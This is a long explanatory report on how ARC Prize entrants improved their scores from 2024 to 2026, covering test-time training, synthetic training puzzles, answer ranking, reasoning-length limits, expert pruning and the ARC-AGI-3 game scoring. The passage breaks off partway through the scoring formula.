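*Product of Experts with LLMs* also reports scores on the public evaluation tasks as the team added one part at a time. It includes a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, for comparison.

| System | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| + test-time training | 40.9% | 44.5% |
| + one answer from each of 16 views | 52.9% | 62.5% |
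| + ranking by product | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| + depth-first search | 61.4% | 71.6% |

For the larger model, test-time training added 26.2 points and answering from 16 views added 18.0. The product rule and the search, the team's more original contributions, added 5.1 and 4.0. These figures depend partly on the order in which the parts were added, since a later part has fewer tasks left to solve.

The scores are also much higher than the 53.5% from the contest, probably mainly because the private tasks are harder. Leakage may also have contributed, since the contest models had trained on public evaluation tasks, and even the 100 tasks held out for testing may have shared ideas with the 300 used for training. But the later version trained only on Re-ARC to avoid this problem and still reached 71.6%.

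### What Barbadillo did differently

Barbadillo used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, a sixteenth as many as the ARChitects' model. His *Solution Summary* describes the entry as an extension of MindsAI's approach, which he worked out from the team's interviews.

His main addition was to train one model both to predict outputs and to generate new input grids for a task, on the theory that the second exercise would give it a better internal representation of the puzzle. In a small experiment on the public evaluation tasks, adding this exercise raised the score from 10.7% to 13.1%. He also created new rules by changing only the inputs or only the outputs of some tasks. For example, doubling the size of every output in the toy puzzle gives the rule "fill the grid and double its size".

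On Kaggle, Barbadillo trained a separate model for each of the 100 hidden tasks, for about 300 steps each, holding back one example at a time. For one of his models, this raised the number of private tasks solved from 11 to 33. Each model then made 96 predictions from augmented versions of its task, and he kept the most common answers. While the GPU was busy, the CPU ran the program-search entry that won in 2020. For each task, he submitted the first answer from each system.

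He tried models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which learned more from each training step, but they were too slow and needed too much memory. The ARChitects worked hard to make an 8-billion-parameter model fit, and found in their own tests that the larger model did better at every stage. The difference in model size probably explains part of the 13.5-point gap between the two entries.

The two teams also had different results with synthetic data. Barbadillo added puzzles from the project that produced ARC-Heavy and saw no significant improvement. He suspected the generated tasks contained too few new ideas. The ARChitects' late run improved with ARC-Heavy, but their model was much larger, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

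Barbadillo also trained models to choose between answers. They put a correct answer in the top two for 81% of public tasks, compared with 70% for voting, but did not help on the leaderboard. He attributed this to test-time training, which had changed the kinds of answers his main model produced, while the models choosing between them had learned from the old kind. The ARChitects avoided this mismatch by using the same retrained model to generate and rank answers.

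### What MindsAI did differently

MindsAI published its method the following year in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025). The system is based on LongT5, an encoder-decoder model. The encoder processes the whole puzzle at once, so its representation of an input grid can use the output that follows it, which isn't possible in a left-to-right model. Cole and Osman found that LongT5 did substantially better than left-to-right models of similar size, though they could not separate the effect of the encoder from other differences in design.

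MindsAI updated all of the model's weights during test-time training instead of using an adapter. To choose an answer, the team had the model solve several rotated and reflected views of the puzzle, returned the answers to the original orientation and took a vote. A vote counts only the answers the model produces, while the ARChitects' rule also uses each candidate's probability in views where the model ranked another answer higher. In the worked example, A would beat B in a vote by two views to one.

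Cole and Osman report these scores on the private tasks:

| Model | Initial training only | + voting | + test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base size, all training data | 5% | 13% | 39% |
| Small, about 10% of the data | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Large, about 10% of the data | 10% | 18% | 26% |

Test-time training tripled the base-size model's score, the same ratio that Barbadillo found. It multiplied the ARChitects' score by 2.4 on the easier public tasks. Akyürek and colleagues, working separately, also more than doubled their score with it.

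The large model started ahead of the base model but finished 13 points behind it. Cole and Osman conclude that test-time training works best when a model has already practiced on very many puzzles. They argue that practice teaches it basic habits, such as looking for a simple rule and checking it against every example, so that test-time training can focus on what is new. This is plausible, but the two models differed in size and training data, and a large model also completes fewer training steps in the same time.

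Cole and Osman say that after the 39% result, further optimization and more training on puzzles brought the system to 58% on the private tasks, 2.5 points above the official figure. The 58% could come from a run scored after the deadline, as the ARChitects' 56.5% did.

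## How did the 2025 winners reach 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2?

The 2025 contest moved to ARC-AGI-2, on which the ARChitects' winning program from 2024 scored only 2.5%.

The new puzzles are larger and more crowded. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Thang and Phuong compare the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2 with its 1,000 training tasks, 767 of which also appear in ARC-AGI-1.

| | Training tasks | Public evaluation tasks |
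|---|---|---|
| Cells in an input grid (median) | 100 | 361 |
| Colors in an input grid (mean) | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Separate colored shapes in an input grid (median) | 6 | 12 |
| Smaller outputs that are just a piece cut from the input | 23.7% | 0.8% |

Size is only part of the difficulty. The designers wanted tasks with several interacting rules, steps that depend on earlier steps, rules that apply only when the grid contains a certain cue, and symbols that the task defines, as in the legend of colors and holes described earlier. A program that can apply each simple rule in such a task may still fail to combine them.

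The contest ran from March 26 to November 3, 2025, and 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries. Chollet and colleagues list these winning scores on the 120 private tasks:

| Place | Team | Score | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NVARC | 24.03% | $25,000 |
| 2 | The ARChitects | 16.53% | $10,000 |
| 3 | MindsAI | 12.64% | $5,000 |
| 4 | Lonnie | 6.67% | $5,000 |
| 5 | Guillermo Barbadillo | 6.53% | $5,000 |

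The winning score equals just under 29 tasks.

### How NVARC made its puzzles

NVARC consisted of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget. *NVARC solution to ARC-AGI-2 2025* lists three components: a pipeline that generates puzzles, an improved version of the ARChitects' 2024 system, and an improved version of the Tiny Recursive Model, a very small network that repeatedly revises its answer.

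Long chains of reasoning would not fit into the twelve-hour run. According to NVIDIA, the team therefore did the compute-intensive reasoning in advance. It used large open-weight models to generate puzzles, then trained a small model on them.

The pipeline used language models to break puzzles down into concepts, then to write descriptions of new puzzles, and then to write the code that produced the grids. The team used stronger models as the work went on.

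Thang and Phuong report that NVARC checked its puzzles by running the code, which removes any puzzle whose program fails. They found no mention of a check that each rule was new or that each puzzle's examples fit only one rule. The toy puzzle shown earlier would pass the code check even though "copy the left column" also fits all its examples.

Duplicates can be common in generated puzzles. For their own collection, Thang and Phuong generated 89,600 candidate programs, no two written the same way. About 35,000 behaved just like another program, in many cases after a rotation or reflection. Their programs came from a fixed grammar and NVARC's from language models, so NVARC's share of duplicates could be much higher or lower.

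NVARC's pipeline produced about 103,000 puzzles. The team augmented these and puzzles from existing collections, such as Re-ARC and ConceptARC, to make 3.26 million training samples, about 31 per puzzle. About 90% of the samples were synthetic.

The team used them to train all the weights of Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, half as many as the 2024 winner's model had. The team also cut the model's vocabulary to 16 tokens, compared with the 64 that the ARChitects had kept.

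### Twelve minutes for each task

With four GPUs and 240 tasks, a contest run allows an average of twelve minutes of GPU time per task.

NVARC gives each GPU one task at a time. In the version the team released, which may differ a little from the contest entry, the program works through these steps:

1. It attaches a new adapter to the model and trains it on 128 augmented versions of the task's examples, made from eight rotations and reflections and 16 recolorings.
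2. It prepares 16 views of each test input.
3. In each view, a depth-first search lists every output grid with a probability above 20%. There can be at most four.
4. It converts the candidates back to the original colors and orientation, and computes the probability of each one in eight new views.
5. It ranks the candidates and submits the top two.

Step 1 takes 3 to 15 minutes and a whole task takes 9 to 23, so the time saved on easy tasks has to offset the extra time spent on slow ones.

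The ranking differs from the ARChitects' product rule. If *h*(*s*) is the number of views in which the search found candidate *s*, and *Pⱼ*(*s*) is its probability in the *j*-th new view, then

score(*s*) = *h*(*s*) + (1/8) × [log *P₁*(*s*) + log *P₂*(*s*) + … + log *P₈*(*s*)]

The second term alone would give the same ranking as the product rule. The first term adds a vote, similar to the one MindsAI used in 2024. Suppose the search finds candidate A in ten views and candidate B in six, and their average log probabilities are −3 and −0.5. A scores 7 and B scores 5.5, so A ranks first, whereas the product rule would put B first.

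Most of the score depends on the test-time training and search done during the run. On the semi-private tasks, Thang and Phuong got an average of 28.96% from the released model. When they left out both steps, and instead sampled answers from the model and had a larger model choose among them, they got 10.42%.

The Tiny Recursive Model probably added little. NVIDIA gives the full entry's semi-private score as 27.64%, and the language model alone scored slightly higher in Thang and Phuong's runs. The released language model may be stronger than the one NVARC entered, but if the Tiny Recursive Model had contributed much, the full entry should still have scored higher than the language model alone.

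Training such a network the usual way takes far more computing than the contest rules allow. Ronan McGovern's *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes one solution, which is to train the network beforehand on 1,280 public tasks, for 48 hours on four H100 GPUs, and then only fine-tune it briefly during the contest run.

### The ARChitects stop writing cell by cell

The ARChitects began 2025 by improving their old system. They started from the stronger model that had missed the 2024 deadline, and trained a separate adapter for each task. They also made the search 4.7 times faster by guessing the next 16 to 32 tokens and checking them together. The speedup let them lower the search threshold from 17% to 7% and consider more candidates. They ranked these candidates using 32 views instead of eight.

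The ARChitects write that this version briefly led the leaderboard in July and reached 16.94% on the semi-private tasks in August, but they decided it would not be enough. A model that writes a grid from the first cell to the last can't go back and change an early cell when a later one shows it was wrong. The team saw the model fail on tasks that required trial and error or simulation, and on diagonal lines.

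The winners' final entry used LLaDA-8B, a masked-diffusion language model. Such a model starts with a grid in which every cell is blank, or masked, and predicts all the cells at once. The program usually keeps some of the predictions, masks the other cells again, and reruns the model. Each cell can therefore depend on every other cell, including those below it and to its right.

To train the model, the team hid random cells in the output grids of known puzzles and had it restore them. They also changed the model's position encoding to record where each cell lies in the grid, covering diagonal directions as well as rows and columns, instead of numbering the cells along a single line. This training took 39 hours on eight H100s. During the contest run, the program trained the model for another 128 steps on each task.

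The most effective change came five days before the deadline. Language models represent each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and vectors can be mixed. If the model is 60% sure that a cell is red and 40% sure that it is blue, ordinary decoding picks one color and discards the doubt. The ARChitects instead fed a mixture back into the model, and added the vector for "masked" to every cell:

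next input for a cell = *w₀e₀* + *w₁e₁* + … + *w₉e₉* + *m*

Here *e₀* to *e₉* are the vectors for the ten colors, the weights *w* come from the model's last prediction, and *m* is the vector for a masked cell. The team believes the model learned in training to treat *m* as a sign that a cell needs improvement, so adding it to every cell makes the model revise the whole grid.

The program repeats this 102 times, with a fresh start halfway through and a different augmentation at each step. On hard tasks the model often switches between several answers. The program counts how often each one appears and submits the two most frequent.

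The model can fill a grid only if it is given the grid's size, so the team trained a second model to predict the size. On the public evaluation tasks, the second model was right about 85% of the time, and the first solved about 30.5% when given the correct size. Multiplying these rates gives an expected score of about 26%, but the entry scored 21.67% on the semi-private tasks. The ARChitects suspect that they had overfitted to the public tasks.

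The new system was a substantial improvement on the 2024 program as entered, as Chollet and colleagues say, but its gain over the ARChitects' own updated version of that program was smaller, at 4.7 points on the semi-private tasks. The new method might have performed better if the team had trained the model to use its own mixed predictions as input, which they think would have made the process more stable.

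### MindsAI and the other entries

MindsAI, now working with Tufa Labs, again relied on test-time training and on combining answers from many augmented versions of a task. Chollet and colleagues also mention new pretraining methods and "tokenizer dropout". In its usual form, tokenizer dropout randomly changes how a text is split into tokens during training, so that the model can't rely on one particular split. The row 1000 might reach the model as "100" and "0" one time, and as "1", "00" and "0" the next. NVARC and the ARChitects gave each cell its own token, so a row could be split in only one way.

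The organizers' description of MindsAI gives its semi-private score, 15.42%, while the results table has its private score, 12.64%.

An earlier leaderboard from Chollet and colleagues shows a different team, Giotto.ai, in first place with 27.08%, but Giotto.ai isn't among the winners. The most likely reason is that it didn't meet the requirement to publish its code before seeing its private score. Otherwise, its score would have had to drop enormously for it to miss the top five.

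Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, describe a system with the same 27.08% score, evidently this one. It uses LongT5, the type of model that MindsAI had favored, with only 200 million parameters and more than 2.3 million synthetic tasks for training. They record how the semi-private score rose:

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| First entry, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters | 3.75% |
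| Better settings | 5.00% |
| Switch to LongT5 | 7.08% |
| Running on all the hidden tasks | 12.08% |
| "Grokking" | 19.86% |
| Reading the grid in two different orders | 25.00% |
| Extra training on repairing damaged tasks | 27.08% |

The score jumped to 12.08% when the team noticed that its program had been attempting only half of the hidden tasks. Grokking added nearly eight points, more than any other change to the method. It means continuing to train a model long after it has fitted its training data, in the hope that it will move from memorizing answers to learning general rules.

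Barbadillo spent most of the year on induction, in which a model writes programs. His system trained on its own failures through hindsight relabeling. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, from the Trelis newsletter, explains that this method keeps a wrong program and replaces the correct output grids with the ones the program produced. In the toy puzzle, a program that colors only the left column is wrong, but it correctly solves another puzzle whose rule is to color the left column, and the model can learn from that.

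*Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge* (Barbadillo, 2025) found that this kind of learning beat search alone when both made the same number of predictions. But the system solved none of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so Barbadillo's 6.53% score must have come from a different program.

### Did NVARC buy its score with data?

A skeptic could say that NVARC's model did well because it had trained on similar puzzles. In its analysis of the 2025 results, ARC Prize made this argument about commercial models, saying that hiding the test tasks does not prevent overfitting if they are very similar to the public tasks and a model has trained on enough material of the same kind. The argument applies at least as well to NVARC, which set out to produce such material. On this view, the team used computing power to cover as many kinds of puzzle as possible, and its 24% score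 reflects how much of the hidden set it covered.

NVIDIA presents the result as efficient learning, in which a small, cheap model adapts to each new puzzle from a few examples. But it also says that the final models "only needed to recognize and adapt patterns", which concedes a good deal to skeptics of that description.

NVARC followed the same basic design as the ARChitects' updated system, but it scored 27.64% on the semi-private tasks, compared with 16.94% for the ARChitects, using a model half the size. The content of the synthetic puzzles is a better explanation for the gap than their number, because the ARChitects' training data included 200,000 tasks from ARC-Heavy, about twice as many as NVARC generated. However, the two teams also started from different models.

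Thang and Phuong give further evidence that the content of training data matters more than its quantity. They continued training NVARC's model on 1,920 records of real ARC tasks, which raised its average semi-private score from 28.96% to 31.72%. When they trained it on those records plus 95,993 tasks from their own generator, it scored 28.61%. The generated tasks did not look much like the real ones. The output had the same shape as the input in 10% of their pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation tasks.

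In another experiment, they trained the model on 36,000 puzzles generated by 72 short programs. Its accuracy on new puzzles from the same programs rose from 5.8% to 61.7%. The improvement did not carry over to the real evaluation tasks, where the model solved 9 of 47 before the training and 8 after.

NVARC probably beat the other teams because its synthetic puzzles were closer to the hidden ones. But training on those puzzles alone does not account for its result, because the same model scored only 10.42% without test-time training and search. Those two methods were not enough by themselves either, since the 2024 winner used both, with much less varied training data, and scored 2.5%.

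The learning also does not seem efficient. NVARC's model needed millions of practice samples to solve about 29 private tasks, while the members of the public who tested ARC-AGI-2 had no training.

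## How did offline entries pass 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026?

The 2026 contest ran from March 25 to November 2, and ARC Prize announced the results on December 4. Entrants had the same hardware and time limit as the year before, but Yi-Chia Chen's winning score of 91.25% was almost four times NVARC's 24.03% in 2025. Tufa Labs came second. Four teams passed 85% and shared the $150,000 bonus. According to the news report *ARC Prize 2026*, Chen won roughly $450,000 in total from the prizes for top scores and for papers.

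The press coverage explains very little about how the winning programs work. EconoTimes reports Chen's score but does not describe the method. The longer news report credits the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation" without saying which entries used them.

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* gives the most detailed account of what changed in 2026. In it, Thang and Phuong describe 189 runs on the semi-private tasks with three open-weight models. Their best score was 56.67%, or 68 tasks. Their experiments show how an offline program could more than double the 2025 winning score, but not how other entries scored about 30 points higher than theirs.

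### Tuning the 2025 winner

Of those 189 runs, 136 used versions of NVARC's 4-billion-parameter model that Thang and Phuong had trained further. The extra training on real ARC tasks, described earlier, raised the model's average from 28.96% to 31.72%.

They then changed how the program divided its time among tasks. The released version limited every task to 20 minutes. The new one started with the tasks predicted to need the least compute, and set each limit between 20 and 50 minutes depending on the time and number of tasks left. Three of the four GPUs also accepted longer inputs, so more of a large puzzle's examples fit. Five runs of this version averaged 33.06%, and the best reached 34.86%.

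Two runs of the same program can get different scores because training and search involve random choices. Repeated runs of the NVARC program had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so single runs of two versions have to differ by about 5.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The total gain of 4.1 points is convincing because the two scores being compared are averages over several runs. The 1.3-point gain from the new schedule could be chance.

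Such a small gain from so many runs suggests that NVARC's design was close to its limit. The larger gains came from models that reason in words before they answer.

### Letting a model think

NVARC had done its heavy reasoning before the contest. In 2026, Thang and Phuong moved the reasoning into the contest run, using Qwen3.8-27B, a model that needs to reason to solve the puzzles. ARC Prize measured the model at 1.5% on the semi-private tasks with reasoning switched off. It scored 9.86% on the contest machine at low reasoning effort and 26.81% at the highest effort.

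None of this worked well until they fixed a fault. The model sometimes produced the marker that ends its turn while it was still reasoning, typically partway through listing the rows of a grid, and the software then returned an empty answer. In a small test at low effort, this happened in 11 of 26 attempts. Blocking the marker until the reasoning was over raised the number of test inputs solved from 5 to 8 out of 13.

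The next problem was the length of the reasoning. When an attempt reaches its token cap, the software inserts a note that time is short, closes the reasoning and makes the model draw a grid. These forced answers are rarely right. The table sorts the 344 attempts described earlier, each capped at 64,000 tokens, by the length of their reasoning.

| Tokens of reasoning | Attempts | Correct | Share correct |
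|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,000 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 16,000 to 24,000 | 14 | 12 | 86% |
| 24,000 to 32,000 | 27 | 21 | 78% |
| 32,000 to 48,000 | 66 | 40 | 61% |
| 48,000 to 56,000 | 41 | 24 | 59% |
| 56,000 to 64,000 | 24 | 10 | 42% |
| Stopped at the cap | 168 | 14 | 8% |

Harder puzzles take longer, which explains some of the drop from 42% to 8% at the cap, but probably not all of it. A model that is still testing possible rules when the software stops it has no finished rule to apply, and a nearly correct answer earns no credit.

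Forced answers also use the most tokens, because each comes only after an attempt has reached the token limit. With the larger model described below, attempts that hit a 64,000-token cap and were wrong used half of all the tokens generated.

One remedy is to spend less time on work other than reasoning. At first, the software made two requests for each attempt, one for the reasoning and one for the answer, and the model had to process the whole chain of thought again for the second. Thang and Phuong changed the program that runs the model to enforce the cap and collect the answer in a single request. In a three-hour test, attempts completed per hour rose from 31.6 to 43.7, and both versions solved 20 of the 59 test inputs.

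### Checking the rule with a program

A program can at least be tested on the examples, where the correct outputs are known, whereas there is no such check for a written answer grid. Qwen3.8-27B never wrote a program on its own in those 344 attempts, so after the model had written its grid, the new software wrote the start of a Python function and had the model fill in the rule.

For the toy puzzle shown earlier, a correct function could look like this:

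```
def transform(grid):
    color = max(max(row) for row in grid)
    return [[color] * len(grid[0]) for row in grid]
```

The function finds the largest number in the grid, which is the number of the one colored cell, and fills the grid with it. The software runs the function on every example. If all the outputs match, it runs the function on the test input and ranks that result ahead of the grid the model drew.

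Passing the examples doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If the second line were `color = max(row[0] for row in grid)`, the function would read only the left column. It would still pass every example but fill the test grid with zeros.

In one test on 172 public test inputs, 37 programs passed all the examples, and 27 of those (73%) were also right on the test input, a far higher share than for the grids the model drew directly. Ranking the programs' answers ahead of those grids raised the number of inputs solved from 41 to 50 without losing any already solved. The programs took 4.5% of the tokens. A correct program also avoids the copying errors a model can make when it draws a large grid, even after it has found the right rule.

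An earlier version used a separate request to get the program, and the score fell from 26.81% to 21.39%. For each of those requests, the model had to reread about 55,000 tokens, and the rereading took about 1.8 of the twelve hours.

These are the main steps in the score of Qwen3.8-27B on the semi-private tasks:

| Change from the row above | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model, two attempts of up to 64,000 tokens | 26.81% |
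| Fine-tuned model, two attempts of up to 32,000 tokens | 28.19% |
| One request per attempt, and two other speedups | 33.61% |
| A program after each answer | 37.22% |
| More heavily compressed weights, extra repair attempts | 36.25% |
| First attempts of up to 48,000 tokens | 37.08% |
| First attempts of up to 56,000 tokens, all started before any second attempt | 44.03% |

Most rows are single runs, so the small changes mean little. Only the switch to one request and the final schedule made a difference large enough to distinguish from chance, and the switch only barely did. But the total gain from the second row to the last, almost 16 points, is too large to be luck, and the fine-tuned model stayed the same across those rows except for the compression of its weights.

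### Training a model on its own reasoning

The fine-tuning in the second row used rejection sampling, in which the model tries puzzles with known answers and then trains only on the reasoning that led to correct grids.

Qwen3.8-27B solved 959 of the 1,076 test inputs in the ARC-AGI-2 training set. Thang and Phuong discarded chains of thought that didn't end on their own, went in circles, or contained phrases such as "I'm stuck" near the end. They kept the shortest remaining one for each training-set input. Adding some from the public evaluation tasks brought the total to 1,036 examples.

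The training had little measurable effect. On the 172 public test inputs, with one attempt of up to 64,000 tokens per input, the trained model solved 63 and the original solved 57. Two other runs of the original with a different sampling setting solved 59 and 64. On 90 inputs for which the training data had included correct reasoning, each model solved 46.

A likely reason is that most of the training examples were too easy. The typical one took about 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Only 136 examples came from the evaluation tasks, which are closer to the hidden tasks, and these took about 38,000 tokens.

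Other training data made the model much worse. One version's training data included 1,284 explanations of puzzle rules, written with the answer already known. That version solved 9 inputs, compared with 37 for the version trained only on the model's own reasoning. It began 149 of its 172 attempts with the words "Solution summary", and all 149 were wrong. It had apparently learned to state a rule without first trying to find one.

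Another version added 452 chains of thought from other companies' models, along with more of Qwen's own. It scored 29.03% in the setup that had produced 44.03%. The other models' reasoning may not have suited Qwen. The new version also tended to finish its reasoning later, so the cap may have cut off more of its attempts. Thang and Phuong did not test which explanation was right.

They also tried giving one of these outside models the correct answer as a hint and telling it never to mention the hint. The model solved 8 of 16 puzzles that earlier attempts had failed to solve, but its reasoning mentioned the hint in all eight. Reasoning that refers to a hint is useless as training data, because a model in the contest doesn't get one.

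### Making room for a larger model

The best result came from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a mixture-of-experts model that has 125 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion of them for each token. Each of its 48 layers contains 512 small networks, called experts, and a component called a router selects 10 of them for each token. This keeps computation low, but all the experts have to stay in memory because the router may select any of them at any time.

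On the contest machine, the weights took up about 17 of the 22 gigabytes on each GPU, leaving little room for the cache. With standard software, the cache held only 94,001 tokens, enough for four attempts at a time. Merlin, a modified version of that software made by other developers, raised this to 547,542 tokens and ran up to 19 attempts at once. In a simulation with first attempts of up to 96,000 tokens, 160 of about 343 hidden test inputs still got no answer. The actual run scored 25.00%.

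Thang and Phuong made room by deleting experts, which requires choosing the ones the model can do without. The obvious candidates are those the router seldom picks. A different method, called REAP, measures how much an expert contributes when the router does pick it:

*Sⱼ* = average of *gⱼ*(*x*) × ‖*fⱼ*(*x*)‖ over the tokens *x* sent to expert *j*

Here *fⱼ*(*x*) is the expert's output, a list of numbers, and ‖*fⱼ*(*x*)‖ is its magnitude. The router's weight *gⱼ*(*x*) scales that output. As an invented example, suppose expert A handles 1,000 tokens with an average contribution of 0.2, and expert B handles 50 tokens with an average of 3. REAP would keep B because its average contribution is larger, whereas ranking experts by how often they are used would keep A.

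The REAP lists were already public, and another developer had made them by recording the model during programming work. To compare lists, Thang and Phuong ran each version three times on 82 public test inputs, 37 of which Qwen3.8-27B had never solved.

| Experts kept per layer | How they were chosen | Correct attempts out of 246 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | No deletions | 78 |
| 384 | REAP | 87 |
| 288 | REAP | 66 |
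| 288 | Most used on ARC puzzles | 58 |
| 288 | REAP, with some nearly unused experts replaced | 80 |

Deleting a quarter of the experts did no measurable harm, and the rise from 78 to 87 could be due to chance. Cutting to 288 experts hurt performance, and choosing experts by usage alone gave the worst result. The successful approach started from the REAP list and replaced about 16 experts per layer that were hardly ever used on ARC puzzles.

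This test checked only grids, so it missed a defect in how the smaller model wrote code. Of 248 programs the model wrote on the contest machine, 91 would not run, mostly because of indentation errors. The deletions had removed experts that the model needed for writing code. Restoring eight experts per layer, chosen mainly for their role in code, cut the share of broken programs from 38% to 5% in a direct comparison.

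The final version had 296 experts per layer. Its cache held almost 2 million tokens and it could work on 56 attempts at once. The score rose as follows:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| All 512 experts | 25.00% |
| 384 experts | 32.64% |
| 288 experts, timeout fault fixed | 44.17% |
| 296 experts, new prompt and several other changes | 53.33% |
| A tool for testing programs during the reasoning | 54.44% and 55.28% (two runs) |
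| Lower token limit for tasks with one test input | 56.67% |

Some of the early gain came from fixing a mistake. In the first two runs, the software stopped any attempt that took more than two hours and restarted it from the beginning. Some attempts needed almost three hours, so they could never finish.

The new prompt stated the size of each grid and put each row on its own line. This change raised the score by about five points in tests on public tasks. The software also began reusing programs. When a program passed all the examples for one test input, the software applied it to the task's other test inputs.

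The tool in the fifth row let the model test up to two programs per attempt before it committed to an answer. After each test, the model received a report of which examples had failed and which cells were wrong. The tool probably helped only a little. In a full-length trial on the public tasks, the version with the tool solved 60.5% of the test inputs, compared with 59.9% for the version without it.

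Memory was so important because this model benefits from long reasoning. It scored about the same as Qwen3.8-27B on the public tasks with two attempts of up to 64,000 tokens. With a single attempt of up to 96,000 tokens, it solved an average of 26 of the 82 test inputs, compared with 13 for the smaller model.

### Entries without a large model

Two other 2026 results came from much smaller systems. AlexNot, Case and Danger's solver, has no neural network. It looks for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples, meaning one that is short and makes few mistakes on them. In the toy puzzle, "fill the grid with the color of the one colored cell" is a much shorter description than a list of every output cell. But "copy the left column" is about as short, so compression can't always separate a right rule from a wrong one. AlexNot keeps a range of likely answers, which helps because the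 contest accepts two.

AlexNot finds these programs with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies its better candidates. Built-in pattern-matchers, based on the core knowledge described earlier, guide the search toward promising candidates. A person can read every step of the resulting programs.

The search takes 30 seconds of processor time per task. Case and Danger put the cost at $0.000035, over 5,000 times less than NVARC's $0.20. They describe AlexNot's 13.33% as on par with the top three private scores of 2025. That is too generous, because AlexNot was scored on public tasks, which anyone can study while writing a solver, and the 2025 teams could not see the private ones.

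The combination of AlexNot and NVARC scored 31.53% on the leaderboard, which Case and Danger take as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together. The evidence is weak, because the released NVARC model averaged 28.96% by itself in Thang and Phuong's runs, and one lucky run could produce the difference of about 2.6 points. Still, even a small gain is worthwhile because AlexNot takes up so little of the run. Combining larger solvers leaves each with much less time. When Thang and Phuong gave NVARC's model the first four and a half hours and Qwen3.8-27B the rest, the score was 40.28%, lower than the 44.03% that Qwen3.8-27B had reached alone.

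The other small system, a model with 76 million parameters, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, according to the news report *ARC Prize 2026*. That is higher than any of Thang and Phuong's runs with NVARC's model, which is about 50 times larger. The small system's makers trained it from scratch rather than starting from an existing language model. The result needs better documentation before it can support strong conclusions, because the report gives it only one sentence, names no authors, and gets at least one other number wrong. It says 90 papers were submitted in 2024, but Chollet and colleagues counted 47 that year and 90 in 2025.

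Earlier networks of this kind did far worse on ARC-AGI-2. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small network trained from scratch on the public training puzzles and the example pairs of the puzzles it has to solve, which takes an hour and a half on one consumer GPU. It solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. If the 35.69% is right, someone made a small network about five times as successful, although the two scores may come from different sets of tasks.

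### Better models or better methods?

The hardware did not change between 2025 and 2026, so the improvement must have come from software. Entrants could download stronger open-weight models, and some of the improvement came from what they did with them. Thang and Phuong's results allow a rough comparison of the two sources of improvement, since one team worked on three models under the same limits.

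| Model | Starting score | Best version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC's model, 4 billion parameters | 28.96% (average) | 33.06% (average) | 4.1 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.81% | 44.03% | 17.2 points |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 25.00% | 56.67% | 31.7 points |

The starting scores for the Qwen models are from the first runs at full reasoning effort, and the timeout fault made Flash-Next's score too low. Even so, replacing the 2025 winner with a newer and much larger model did not help at first, and better methods did not improve the old model's score much. The large gains came from using both, because the new models could solve many more puzzles but only when the software gave them enough tokens to finish. The rise therefore can't be sensibly divided into a percentage from models and a percentage from methods.

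The entrants' own contribution to the Qwen3.8-27B result was mostly engineering. Their fine-tuning made little difference, while scheduling, single requests and program checks made a lot. Some of the engineering behind the Flash-Next result also came from outside the contest, including the Merlin software and the REAP lists. A team in 2026 could build on a year of other people's work on running large models on small machines.

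On the games track, Tufa Labs gave more of the credit to the models. According to ARC Prize's account of the first milestone, in June, the team's program ran Qwen 3.6, an earlier model of the same family, and the team attributed its gains to better base models and the ability to process images. It kept its own software simple and found that hand-built tools made results worse. Tufa Labs may have worked differently on ARC-AGI-2. The 76-million-parameter model is evidence against crediting the base models, because it did not rely on a downloaded language model and still appears to have beaten the 2025 winner.

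Better scheduling alone would not have brought Thang and Phuong's fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B to 85%. They gave the model between 8 and 22 attempts at each public test input and counted an input as solved if any attempt was right. The model scored 59.6%, so even a perfect way of choosing among its answers would have left it 25 points short. The four teams above 85% must have had programs that could solve many puzzles this model never solved. They may have had a stronger model, far more effective training, or a different kind of solver.

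## How did entrants fare when the prize moved to interactive games?

The other 2026 track, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive games instead of example pairs. A program receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, makes a move, and receives the result. It is given no instructions on what the moves do or how to win, so it has to work these out by playing, then use what it has learned on harder levels of the same game.

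*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report on the benchmark, describes games in which players press one of five keys, undo a move, or click a cell. Each game uses some of these actions. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help. The first level is easy enough that random play sometimes completes it, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

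The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 hidden, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for the contest. It made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics, so that practice on the public games would help less.

### Scoring by the number of moves

The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares a program with people who were also playing for the first time. Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the foundation ranked those who finished by how few moves they made, and took the upper-median player's count as the baseline (the third-best of four or five, for example). If the baseline is *h* moves and the program takes *a*, then

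level score = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

A program that needs twice as many moves as the baseline earns 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many earns 1%. The cap keeps a single lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The foundation's printed formula squares the cap as well, which would allow 132%, but its explanation gives 115% as the maximum.)

Later levels count for more. If a game has *n* levels and the program finishes the first *k*, then

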